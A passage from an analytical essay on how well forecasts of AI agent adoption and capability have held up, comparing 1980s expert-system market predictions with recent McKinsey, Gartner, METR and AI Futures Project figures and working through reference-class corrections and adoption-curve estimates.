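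The respondents also differ. Of the 1,490 McKinsey respondents who described their own use of AI, 72% were executives or senior managers and 13% had no management role. Executives know about the projects they have approved but may not know whether anyone uses the results. People interested in AI are also more likely to complete a long survey about it.

Gartner's June 2025 release shows how far answers like these can be from actual use. In a January 2025 poll of 3,412 Gartner webinar attendees, 61% said their organisations had made significant or conservative investments in agentic AI. Yet Gartner estimated that less than 1% of business applications included agentic AI in 2024, and that agents made 0% of day-to-day work decisions that year.

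McKinsey and Gartner both sell advice about AI, so they benefit when executives worry about falling behind. Their figures may still be accurate, and McKinsey did publish the unwelcome result on profits. Their surveys are most useful for comparing one year with the next, when the questions and the kind of respondent stay much the same. The official figures are better for estimating the share of all businesses that use AI.

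### Capability forecasts that were too low

Forecasts of what agents can do have a different record. The most common measure of this ability is the "50%-task-completion time horizon" (50% time horizon) from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it. It is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes humans, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

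METR times skilled people on each task, then has the model attempt it several times and fits a curve on which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. One way to write the curve is *p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls. For example, if *h* were 10 hours and *b* were 0.86 (both invented), the model would succeed on half of 10-hour tasks and 80% of 2-hour tasks. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

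The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) had put the long-run doubling time at about 210 days. Extending that trend from March 2025 would have given about 7.5 hours by November 2026, a forecast ratio of 0.28.

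Some forecasters expected faster progress, and the most aggressive were too optimistic about 2025. ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for a horizon of 8 hours by August 2025, but GPT-5, released that month, reached about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, also predicted faster progress than occurred. Two of its writers estimated that progress on its measurable predictions for 2025 was at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, later raised this to about 75% as more data arrived.

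The errors changed direction in 2026. In January, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 60% chance of a result between 15 and 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, up from about 5 for the best model when Cotra made the forecast. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called the forecast much too conservative. Yet the November figure was 27 hours, only slightly above the forecast, which gives a forecast-to-result ratio of 0.9. The new tasks make the comparison inexact, but the original forecast looks more accurate than Cotra's later criticism of it.

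The AI Futures Project repeatedly moved its forecasts earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August the dates moved only slightly earlier.

A larger revision followed in November. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. The AI Futures Project calculated that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that result had been less than 4% even under the project's most aggressive model.

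*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. It also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. These forecasts relied most on METR's assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't examine it. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times.

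### How well the tests represent real work

Two statistical checks suggest that the trend in task length is more reliable than any single figure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Some of the early growth in task length was therefore easier than it looked, because going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

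A bigger objection is that METR's original tasks are tidier than ordinary work. Each is self-contained, and a computer can check the answer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that an 8-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a professional's day of work. The work AI can do is closer to what a new employee or freelancer with no knowledge of the project could do in that time.

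Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of the length of tasks AI models can complete with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates based on METR's tests were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also gives a ratio of 133 for OpenAI, but it compares the best model from any company with OpenAI's own result. The ratio of 33 is fairer because it compares the same models.

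Even that ratio may exaggerate the difference in ability. Some real tasks are impossible for anyone, perhaps because a file is missing or the request contradicts itself. Suppose this is true of 15% of tasks at every length. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, the invented model above must then complete 94% of the possible ones, so its 80% horizon falls from 2 hours to 24 minutes even though its ability hasn't changed. A manager deciding how much work to hand over would still care about the 24 minutes, because the agent will be given impossible tasks too and somebody has to notice when it fails.

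METR's November report also included tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's researchers found none of the AI-designed tests useful, and models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. The newest models had still improved at designing tests, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar".

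Capability has grown much faster than adoption. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured rose from about 2 hours to about 12. Between the summers of 2025 and 2026, the share of McKinsey's respondents whose organisations at least experimented with agents rose from 62% to roughly 64%, combining the figures for large and smaller organisations. Even a forecaster who knew exactly how capable the models would become would have needed to forecast separately how quickly companies would use them.

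### Software work

AI capability and adoption have moved most closely together in programming. Training works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can by running a program's tests. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, probably for this reason. Programmers can also undo a bad change, and they already keep their work in files that an agent can read. Many of the other obstacles that slowed the adoption of diagnostic programs, such as having to type in each case, never arose.

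Agents spread fastest inside technology companies. In 2025, 24% of respondents from that industry reported using agents in software engineering, the highest figure for any function in any industry in McKinsey's *Agentic AI advances*. A year later it was 31%. Across all industries, however, agents were about as common in IT departments and in managing company knowledge as in software engineering, at 10–12% of respondents each. People clearly use coding agents more intensively than other agents, but the number of organisations that have scaled them is at most slightly higher.

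Revenue shows that intensity better than the surveys do. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that Anthropic's Claude Code, then about a year old, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year in early 2026. That is about three times what North America spent on expert systems in 1993, adjusted for inflation. But rapid growth has not guaranteed that companies meet their own forecasts. In October 2026, OpenAI's total revenue was reportedly $20 billion below earlier projections, according to *The Wire* (2026) from AI Forecast Ledger, a site that tracks predictions about AI.

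The best-known forecast about coding came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By October, he said this was true within Anthropic and at some of its customers. Google, which also builds leading AI models, reported that AI was generating nearly half of its code, so the forecast ratio there was about 1.8. The ratio for all the world's software was surely higher, but nobody has a reliable count. Amodei seems to have been right about his own company but to have expected others to catch up much sooner than they did.

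The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of how much more software people get. AI Forecast Ledger describes an October 2026 study which found that coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people could not review the code quickly enough. If programmers spend 30% of their time writing code and an agent reduces that to zero, they can finish at most 43% more work (1/0.7 = 1.43). Any extra time spent checking the agent's code reduces that gain and can eliminate it.

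Tinkoff and colleagues found that 32% of respondents' organisations had decided against buying at least one product or feature because they could build it themselves with coding agents. This complicates forecasts based on vendors' sales. Gartner's best case of $450 billion in 2035 assumes a market for business applications of about $1.5 trillion. If customers build more of their own software, that market could fall short even while agents do a great deal of work, and a sales forecast would not count that work. In 1993, too, almost two-thirds of American AI spending went on systems that companies and the military built for themselves.

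### Forecasts that are not yet due

Most forecasts of agent deployment still lie ahead. The table lists those with a date, including the two capability forecasts from November 2026.

| Due | Forecast | Source | Likely difficulty in scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 40% of business applications include task-specific agents | Gartner, August 2025 | Definition of an agent; "up to" |
| Mid-2027 | 39% of organisations using AI cut employment because of it | Tinkoff and colleagues, 2026 | Managers must judge whether AI was the cause |
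| End of 2027 | Companies cancel over 40% of agent projects | Gartner, June 2025 | No fixed set of projects |
| 2027 | A third of agent systems combine agents with different skills | Gartner, August 2025 | Few companies publish their designs |
| 2027 | AI can replace a company's human researchers (likely) | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company could have such an AI and keep its staff |
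| Before 2028 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks (35–65% chance) | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | One result can't refute a probability near 50% |
| 2028 | Agents make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions | Gartner, June 2025 | No agreed way to count decisions |
| 2028 | 33% of business applications include agentic AI | Gartner, June 2025 | Conflicts with the 40% forecast for 2026 |
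| 2028 | A third of user experiences move from applications to agents | Gartner, August 2025 | "User experience" has no unit |
| 2029 | Half of knowledge workers learn to work with, govern or create agents | Gartner, August 2025 | A short training course might count |
| 2035 | Agents bring in 30% of business-application revenue | Gartner, August 2025 | Revised to a best case |

The forecast about work decisions is the only one in the table that directly concerns autonomy, and it may be the hardest to check. Anthropic's usage records show how long agents work and how often people interrupt them, but not what share of a company's decisions agents make. An agent that sorts 10,000 emails a day could make more decisions than everyone in an office combined, so the result could be anywhere from almost 0% to well over 15%, depending on whether sorting an email counts as a decision.

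## How far the old record should change a forecast about agents

An old forecasting error can help correct a new forecast only if its cause still applies. IRD's forecast of the AI market was about nine times too high. If the whole error came from the cost of writing rules by hand, it is irrelevant to agents, which get most of their knowledge from training data, but if it came from analysts trusting vendors' order books, it is still relevant. So it makes sense to identify the causes before dividing a forecast about agents by nine.

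### Senator's comparison of the two booms

Senator makes the most direct comparison between the expert-systems boom and the current one, partly by counting how often each technology appears in paper titles at AAAI, a leading AI conference. Eight papers at the first conference, in 1980, had "expert" or "expert system" in the title. The count for large language models rose from two in 2023 to 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025.

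The difference in investment is even larger. Senator puts investment at about $1 billion in 1985 and over $252 billion in 2024. That is about 86 times as much after inflation, though the later figure covers every kind of AI. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone was spending nearly $40 billion a year on computing, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Senator also points out that manufacturers in the 1980s made specialised machines in small numbers and sold them mainly to research laboratories, whereas today's AI chips come from some of the richest companies in the world and are part of ordinary computing infrastructure. A Lisp machine was a poor purchase for anyone who later gave up on expert systems, but the operator of a data centre can switch to whichever model works best.

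Senator cites an estimate by MIT's NANDA project that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing, while Gill found that about a third of commercial expert systems were still thriving after five years. This contrast makes the current boom look too bad relative to the 1980s, because Gill started from a catalogue of commercial applications, which left out many prototypes that never got that far.

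According to Senator, a boom can end in three ways. In "disillusionment", inflated expectations are not met, investment stops and companies end their pilots, as happened with expert systems. In "realism", expectations fall slowly while people learn what the technology is good for and build it into larger products. In "explosion", the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet did. Senator thinks and hopes that language models will end in realism, but does not rule out explosion.

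This forecast has no dates or probabilities, so it can't be scored. The same technology can also have more than one of these endings. Internet companies' shares crashed in 2000, but the internet still transformed commerce. Expert-system vendors more than doubled their revenue between 1988 and 1993, a period Senator classes as disillusionment. If AI companies' shares collapsed in 2027, some spending forecasts would fail, but the number of companies using agents in 2030 would still be uncertain.

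### Old problems that agents still have

The best reason to apply the old record to agents is that they also need integration with a company's other systems and procedures. At an airline, several employees may deal with the same reservation over several days. Senator argues that the database is the core technology in such a business, so an AI program has to work closely with it. Stand-alone expert systems did not, and an agent that can't reach the reservation records will be no more useful than they were.

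Factory robots had the same trouble. In *AI: great expectations*, a magazine column from March 1988, the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that impressive demonstrations had obscured how hard it was to fit robots into a complete manufacturing operation. The robots were useful, but much less so than startups had predicted in their business plans.

Most companies have not yet redesigned their work around AI. Tinkoff and colleagues found that nearly three-quarters of "high performers" had fundamentally redesigned their workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of other organisations. Only 92 respondents came from high performers. The redesign also may not have caused the gains, since well-run companies may be better at both redesigning work and making money. If it did, most companies still have a slow redesign ahead of them, and better models won't remove all of that work.

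Agents still need maintenance, though of a different kind. About half of XCON's rules changed every year, largely because Digital kept changing its products. An agent configuring the same orders could read the new catalogue without waiting for someone to turn it into rules. But people also write long instructions for agents. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. In the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that, by Google's own account, the prompt was many thousands of lines long. A company that relied on such a document would have to keep it up to date and check that changing one instruction didn't interfere with another.

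Google's announcement also shows that sellers still have a reason to make their products look as good as possible. The company did not release the prompt, the code or the agents' logs, so outsiders could not tell how many attempts the project took or whether the agents copied existing code. Kapoor and Narayanan's group still counted it as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods with little or no help. Even if the demonstration was genuine, it may be a poor guide to what an ordinary customer would get for $900.

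### What is different about agents

An expert system could contain only what an expert managed to put into words. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that the most valuable knowledge can't be written as if-then rules. Cheng's example is a cook in an ancient Chinese story who carves an ox. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on how hard he has just pushed. A language model can learn relationships like these from examples.

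Cheng claims to prove that no readable rules could fully describe a language model, but the proof doesn't work. Cheng reasons that such rules would amount to an expert system, and that expert systems are weaker than language models. But the expert systems that turned out weaker had at most tens of thousands of rules. A set of a trillion rules might do much better, although nobody could write it.

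Acquiring knowledge was the largest expense of an expert system, and each customer had to pay it. Developers of language models pay most of that expense once and spread it over millions of users. But they can't supply knowledge that exists only inside the customer's company, such as which late payers the sales manager always forgives. *Lab vs. Life*, Second Thoughts' analysis of Kapoor and Narayanan's work, quotes their observation that much of what an organisation knows is not written down.

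Agents are also general. An expert system needed a new project for every task, while an employee can try an agent on a new task in minutes, often without asking anyone. One agent might do 50 jobs in a week and never repeat most of them, so a forecast of the number of systems, like Du Pont's 2,000, has no close equivalent for agents.

Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $10 in model fees today would cost 77 cents in a year and 6 cents in two. Individual measurements vary widely. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, which is more than 80-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates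 of 24.5-fold and 3.2-fold a year for two mathematics tests.

Lower prices speed up adoption only if price was holding customers back. Expert-system shells also became far cheaper in the 1980s, yet most copies of the $249 VP-Expert probably never produced a working system, because adding the knowledge was still expensive. With agents, the expense that cheaper models don't reduce is probably the time people spend setting them up and checking their work. If a task costs $1 in model fees and $9 in staff time for checking, free models would save only a tenth of the total.

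Lower prices also do not guarantee lower bills. In Tinkoff and colleagues' report, Michael Chui of McKinsey observed that the amount of text companies processed with models was growing faster than the price was falling.

The strongest reason to discount the old record is how quickly agents are improving. MYCIN matched specialists in 1979, yet the diagnostic programs on sale 15 years later still helped doctors only a little. On METR's tests, agents went from one-hour tasks to 27-hour tasks in 20 months. This faster improvement could also affect whether projects survive. An abandoned expert system stayed as it was until someone rewrote its rules, but a company that gave up on an agent in 2025 can try the same job again with a 2026 model. Some cancelled agent projects will therefore be restarted, which was much rarer with expert systems.

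### Whether adoption has a speed limit

*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI will transform the economy over decades, however quickly the models improve. The essay also calls electricity and the internet normal, so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

The essay divides the path from laboratory to economy into four stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people adopt the products, and organisations, laws and habits change to suit them. Each stage takes time, and the early stages need feedback from the later ones. A chess program can become superhuman in hours by playing against itself, but Waymo's driverless cars took about two decades because their developers had to learn from real streets, where mistakes can kill people.

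The essay also cites a study that distinguishes how many people use generative AI from how much they use it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used it, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor had looked only at the most cautious users. A hospital that wanted software to predict sepsis had to hold meetings, sign a contract, connect the software and train its doctors. With language models, doctors skipped those steps and just started typing in questions. The project mainly argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, above all the AI companies, which face little regulation and can use better AI to build better AI.

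The two sides cite different figures about doctors. The AI Futures Project relies on a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer the American Medical Association's finding that about 12% used AI to help with diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. That share had reached only 17% by early 2026, although hundreds of thousands of clinicians took up OpenEvidence in two and a half years. Doctors seem to get the technology quickly, as the AI Futures Project argues, but they use it cautiously for diagnosis, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue.

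The guide also warns against confusing deployment with diffusion. OpenAI can offer a new feature to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but almost a year after it released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on a given day. The example also partly supports the other side, because use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. At least one barrier to diffusion was therefore the model menu, which OpenAI could change at any time.

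*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that the effects of AI may be gradual only at first. Adoption usually starts slowly, even for technologies that later spread everywhere, so slow adoption in 2025 fits both this view and the view that the effects will stay gradual.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow for one major exception. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 conference talk, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example from recursive self-improvement, where AI systems develop ever better AI systems. That November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expected people and organisations to be the main bottleneck. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. This is evidence that AI has begun to accelerate its own development, but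 not that a discontinuity has occurred.

A forecaster can treat the exception as a separate case. If *p* is the chance of such a break before the forecast's date, the overall probability of an outcome is (1 − *p*) × *P*₁ + *p* × *P*₂, where *P*₁ is its probability without a break and *P*₂ its probability after one. The record of expert systems is useful for estimating *P*₁ but almost useless for estimating *P*₂. Suppose *p* is 25%, and the chance that most large companies will rely on agents by 2029 is 30% without a break and 80% after one (all three figures are invented). The overall probability is then 42.5%.

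The old record is also poor evidence about misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker can do harm without waiting for an organisation to adopt the technology.

### How people misremember AI hype

In 2016 Muehlhauser examined the common view that people should discount new predictions about AI because it has disappointed so often. He checked the original sources for the most famous failures and found that some were less clear-cut than is usually claimed.

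In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article contained obvious mistakes, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Another pioneer, Herbert Simon, did write in 1960 that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within 20 years. He was wrong about that, but he wasn't predicting the end of human work, because in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs that needed flexibility, including some manual work and personal service.

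Many researchers were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, while 42% thought it would take more than 50 years. Muehlhauser still concluded that the early field was too optimistic and that hype peaked between 1956 and 1973. But those forecasts were about general intelligence, so they belong in a different reference class from forecasts of how many companies would buy a narrow, useful program.

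In 2025, Brooks pleaded "guilty to overstating" a forecast that he had ridiculed in a 1988 column. In it, he wrote that a Stanford professor had predicted in 1962 that people would soon talk to neural networks in English and that programming would be obsolete by 1963. When Brooks went back to the professor's paper, he found a proposal for a machine that people would teach instead of program.

Later accounts can exaggerate successes too. In a standard textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write that the AI industry had reached "billions of dollars" by 1988. The Commerce Department estimated the world market at only $900 million in 1993. The textbook figure includes robots and hardware, which may explain the difference. But anyone who checked *Financial World*'s forecast of $2 billion for 1990 against the textbook would find it about right or too low, whereas by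 Phillips's figures it was five times too high.

### Reference-class correction

Reference-class correction adjusts a new forecast by the typical error of similar past forecasts. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the idea in the 1970s, and transport planners use it to correct construction budgets.

1. Write the forecast with a date, a quantity and a scope. Suppose an analyst predicts that companies will spend $100 billion on agents in 2030.
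2. Choose a set of similar past forecasts, ideally before looking at how they turned out. Here the set is the four forecasts of AI spending from the 1980s with the firmest figures, by IRD, INPUT, *Financial World* and Arthur D. Little.
3. Calculate each forecast ratio. These are 8.9, 2.2, 5 and 30.
4. Find the typical ratio, *R*, with the geometric mean. It is 7.4.
5. Divide the new forecast by *R*. This gives about $14 billion.
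6. Allow for doubt about whether the old cases apply by dividing by *R*^*w* instead, where *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. With *w* = 0.5, the corrected forecast is $37 billion.
7. Give a range that reflects how much the old ratios varied.

Four forecasts are too few to support a precise correction. A conventional 95% range for the typical ratio runs from about 1.3 to 42, so the fully corrected forecast could be anywhere from $2 billion to $78 billion. Most people would already expect a figure in that range without consulting the 1980s record.

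Even this range is too narrow because it treats the four errors as independent. Three of the ratios use the same rough outcome, Phillips's $400 million for 1990. If the true figure was $800 million, all three ratios would halve and the typical ratio would fall to 4.4. The forecasters probably also got their information from the same few vendors, so their forecasts are closer to one independent observation than to four.

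The choice of cases matters just as much. Without Arthur D. Little's $12 billion forecast, the kind of extreme failure people remember best, the typical ratio is 4.6. Adding Ovum's 1988 growth forecast, with a ratio of about 1.5, and the three overestimates in Harmon's table of tool sales lowers the typical ratio for all eight to 3.3. Those four forecasts did better partly because they looked only one to five years ahead.

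The weight *w* has to be judged rather than calculated, because it depends on which causes of error still apply. A weight of around 0.5 seems reasonable for a sales forecast by a vendor or market analyst, since the incentives are much the same as before but the cost of knowledge engineering has largely disappeared. The weight should be close to 0 for a forecast of what agents will be able to do. Extending METR's earlier trend gave a figure for November 2026 that was far too low, and dividing it by anything above 1 would have made it even lower.

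### Job cuts in 2027

The correction works better when the old and new forecasts come from the same survey. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* reports that 32% of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year. In 2026, 14% reported that it had, and 39% expected cuts over the following year. If respondents are wrong by the same ratio again, about 17% (39% × 14/32) will report cuts in 2027.

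Correcting for large and small cuts separately gives the same result. In 2025, 12% of respondents expected cuts of more than a tenth of the workforce and 20% expected smaller ones, but only 6% and 8% reported them. Respondents therefore overestimated large cuts by a factor of 2 and small ones by a factor of 2.5. In 2026, 14% expected large cuts and 26% expected small ones. Dividing by these factors gives 7% and 10%, or 17% in total.

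If respondents overestimate by the same 18 percentage points instead of the same ratio, 21% will report cuts. If nothing changes from 2026, 14% will. The 17% estimate has a sampling error of about three points either way, so the 2027 survey may not distinguish between these possibilities.

However, the correction could easily turn out to be a mistake. If 35% report cuts in the survey, respondents' expectations were nearly right and the correction made the forecast much worse. That might happen if companies put off cuts in 2025 until the agents were good enough. One earlier result can't rule this out, no matter how many people it was based on.

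For a fair test in 2027, McKinsey will need to ask the same question again, preferably of some of the same people.

### When most large companies will be scaling agents

The other example starts from an observed trend. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of large organisations scaling agents in at least one business function rose from 27% to 40%. How long will it take to reach 80%?

Adoption often follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, fastest around the halfway point and slow again at the end. The simplest is the logistic curve, *s* = 1/(1 + e^−(*a* + *rt*)), where *s* is the share of adopters, *t* is time in years, and *a* and *r* set the starting point and the speed. On this curve, ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)) rises by *r* every year. It was −0.99 at 27% and −0.41 a year later at 40%, so *r* is 0.59. To reach 80%, it must rise another 1.79, to 1.39. At 0.59 a year, that takes 3.0 years, or until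 the middle of 2029.

One way to slow this projection is to scale it by IRD's error. IRD expected the AI market to grow 114-fold in ten years, but it grew 13-fold. In logarithms, actual growth was 0.54 of the forecast (ln 12.9/ln 114). If agents spread at 0.54 of the observed pace, large organisations will reach 80% adoption in 5.6 years, at about the start of 2032.

This correction is probably too severe. IRD's figure was a forecast, and it may have been influenced by vendors who wanted to attract investors, whereas the rise from 27% to 40% has already happened. The companies behind that rise already had old databases, cautious managers and agents that made mistakes, so the trend reflects those obstacles and applying IRD's discount would count them twice.

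The logistic curve also has a slowdown built in, whereas IRD forecast exponential growth. If the share of large organisations scaling agents kept multiplying by 40/27 each year, it would reach 80% in 1.8 years. It is fairer to apply IRD's discount to that exponential forecast, which gives 3.3 years, close to the uncorrected logistic answer. The second column of figures below accounts for the surveys being ten months apart, which makes the observed growth faster.

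| Method | Years to 80% if the surveys were a year apart | Years allowing for the ten-month gap |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Logistic curve | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Exponential growth at 0.54 of the pace | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Logistic curve at 0.54 of the pace | 5.6 | 4.8 |

Observed trends can also mislead, so a better discount would be based on how other observed trends held up. INPUT measured 77% growth in the AI market from 1984 to 1985. Over the next five years, the market's logarithmic growth rate was about 0.44 times that, because many early customers had been experimenting and did not come back. METR's time horizons grew about 1.6 times as fast as their earlier trend, also in logarithms. Extrapolation would have overestimated growth in the first case and underestimated it in the second, so these two cases don't support a standard discount.

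The agent survey contains a better reason to doubt the three-year estimate. The share of large organisations using agents, even in pilots, rose only from 70% to 73%. On its own logistic curve, that share would reach 81% by mid-2029. For 80% to be scaling agents by then, almost every organisation using them would have to be past the pilot stage, and in 2026 nearly half were not. Unless many more organisations start using agents than the curve projects, reaching 80% will take longer than three years.

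Two survey results are also too few to fit a curve reliably. If the 2025 group of large organisations was about as big as the 595 in 2026, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 2 to 5 years for 80% of them to be scaling agents. Among smaller organisations, the share scaling agents rose from 21% to 22%, and the same method puts 80% about 45 years away. A 2026 result of 23% would have cut that to about 22 years.

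### Which reference class to use

To correct a new claim about agents, a forecaster can compare it with either the expert-system forecasts or the first forecasts about AI agents and other recent AI. The two sets have nearly opposite strengths.

| | Expert-system forecasts | Recent AI forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Hand-written rules | The same as in the new forecast, or close to it |
| Time between forecast and outcome | Up to several decades | About two years at most |
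| Long-term survival of systems | A survey after five years | No results yet |
| Capability | Mostly too optimistic | Too optimistic in 2025, often too pessimistic in 2026 |
| Main weakness | Few cases, with famous failures overrepresented | One short period of rapid growth |

For the next year or two, recent forecasts deserve more weight than the expert-system record, especially if the same people answer the same question again. For example, earlier answers from McKinsey's respondents are better evidence of what they will say next than Arthur D. Little's old forecasts are. Recent forecasts are also the only sensible guide to capability, because METR's results show nothing like the slow progress of the 1980s.

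The older cases deserve more weight for outcomes that take longer to appear, such as how much software companies will earn from agents by 2035. The recent cases cover only a boom, so a forecaster who used them alone would have no example of what happens when early customers stop buying. The older cases are also more useful when the forecast comes from someone selling the product or depends on many institutions changing how they work.

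A forecast that covers both capability and deployment needs to be split into those two parts before past records can help adjust it. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide discusses a 2021 forecast in which Daniel Kokotajlo, later one of the writers of *AI 2027*, described what he expected the world to look like in 2026. They judged his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but thought he had mostly got the social effects wrong, and Kokotajlo agreed. Applying a single discount to the whole forecast would have made his technical predictions less accurate.

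Forecasts should also rely less on the old record as results for agents come in. Suppose a company plans to have 2,000 agents in regular service by 2031. Nobody has five years of data on agents, so it could start from Gill's finding that a third of expert systems lasted that long, which is about 80% surviving each year. After a year, the company can use its own survival rate instead. If 90% of its agents are still in use, and the same share survives each year after that, 59% will last five years. The company could then plan to replace far fewer of them than the 1980s record would suggest.
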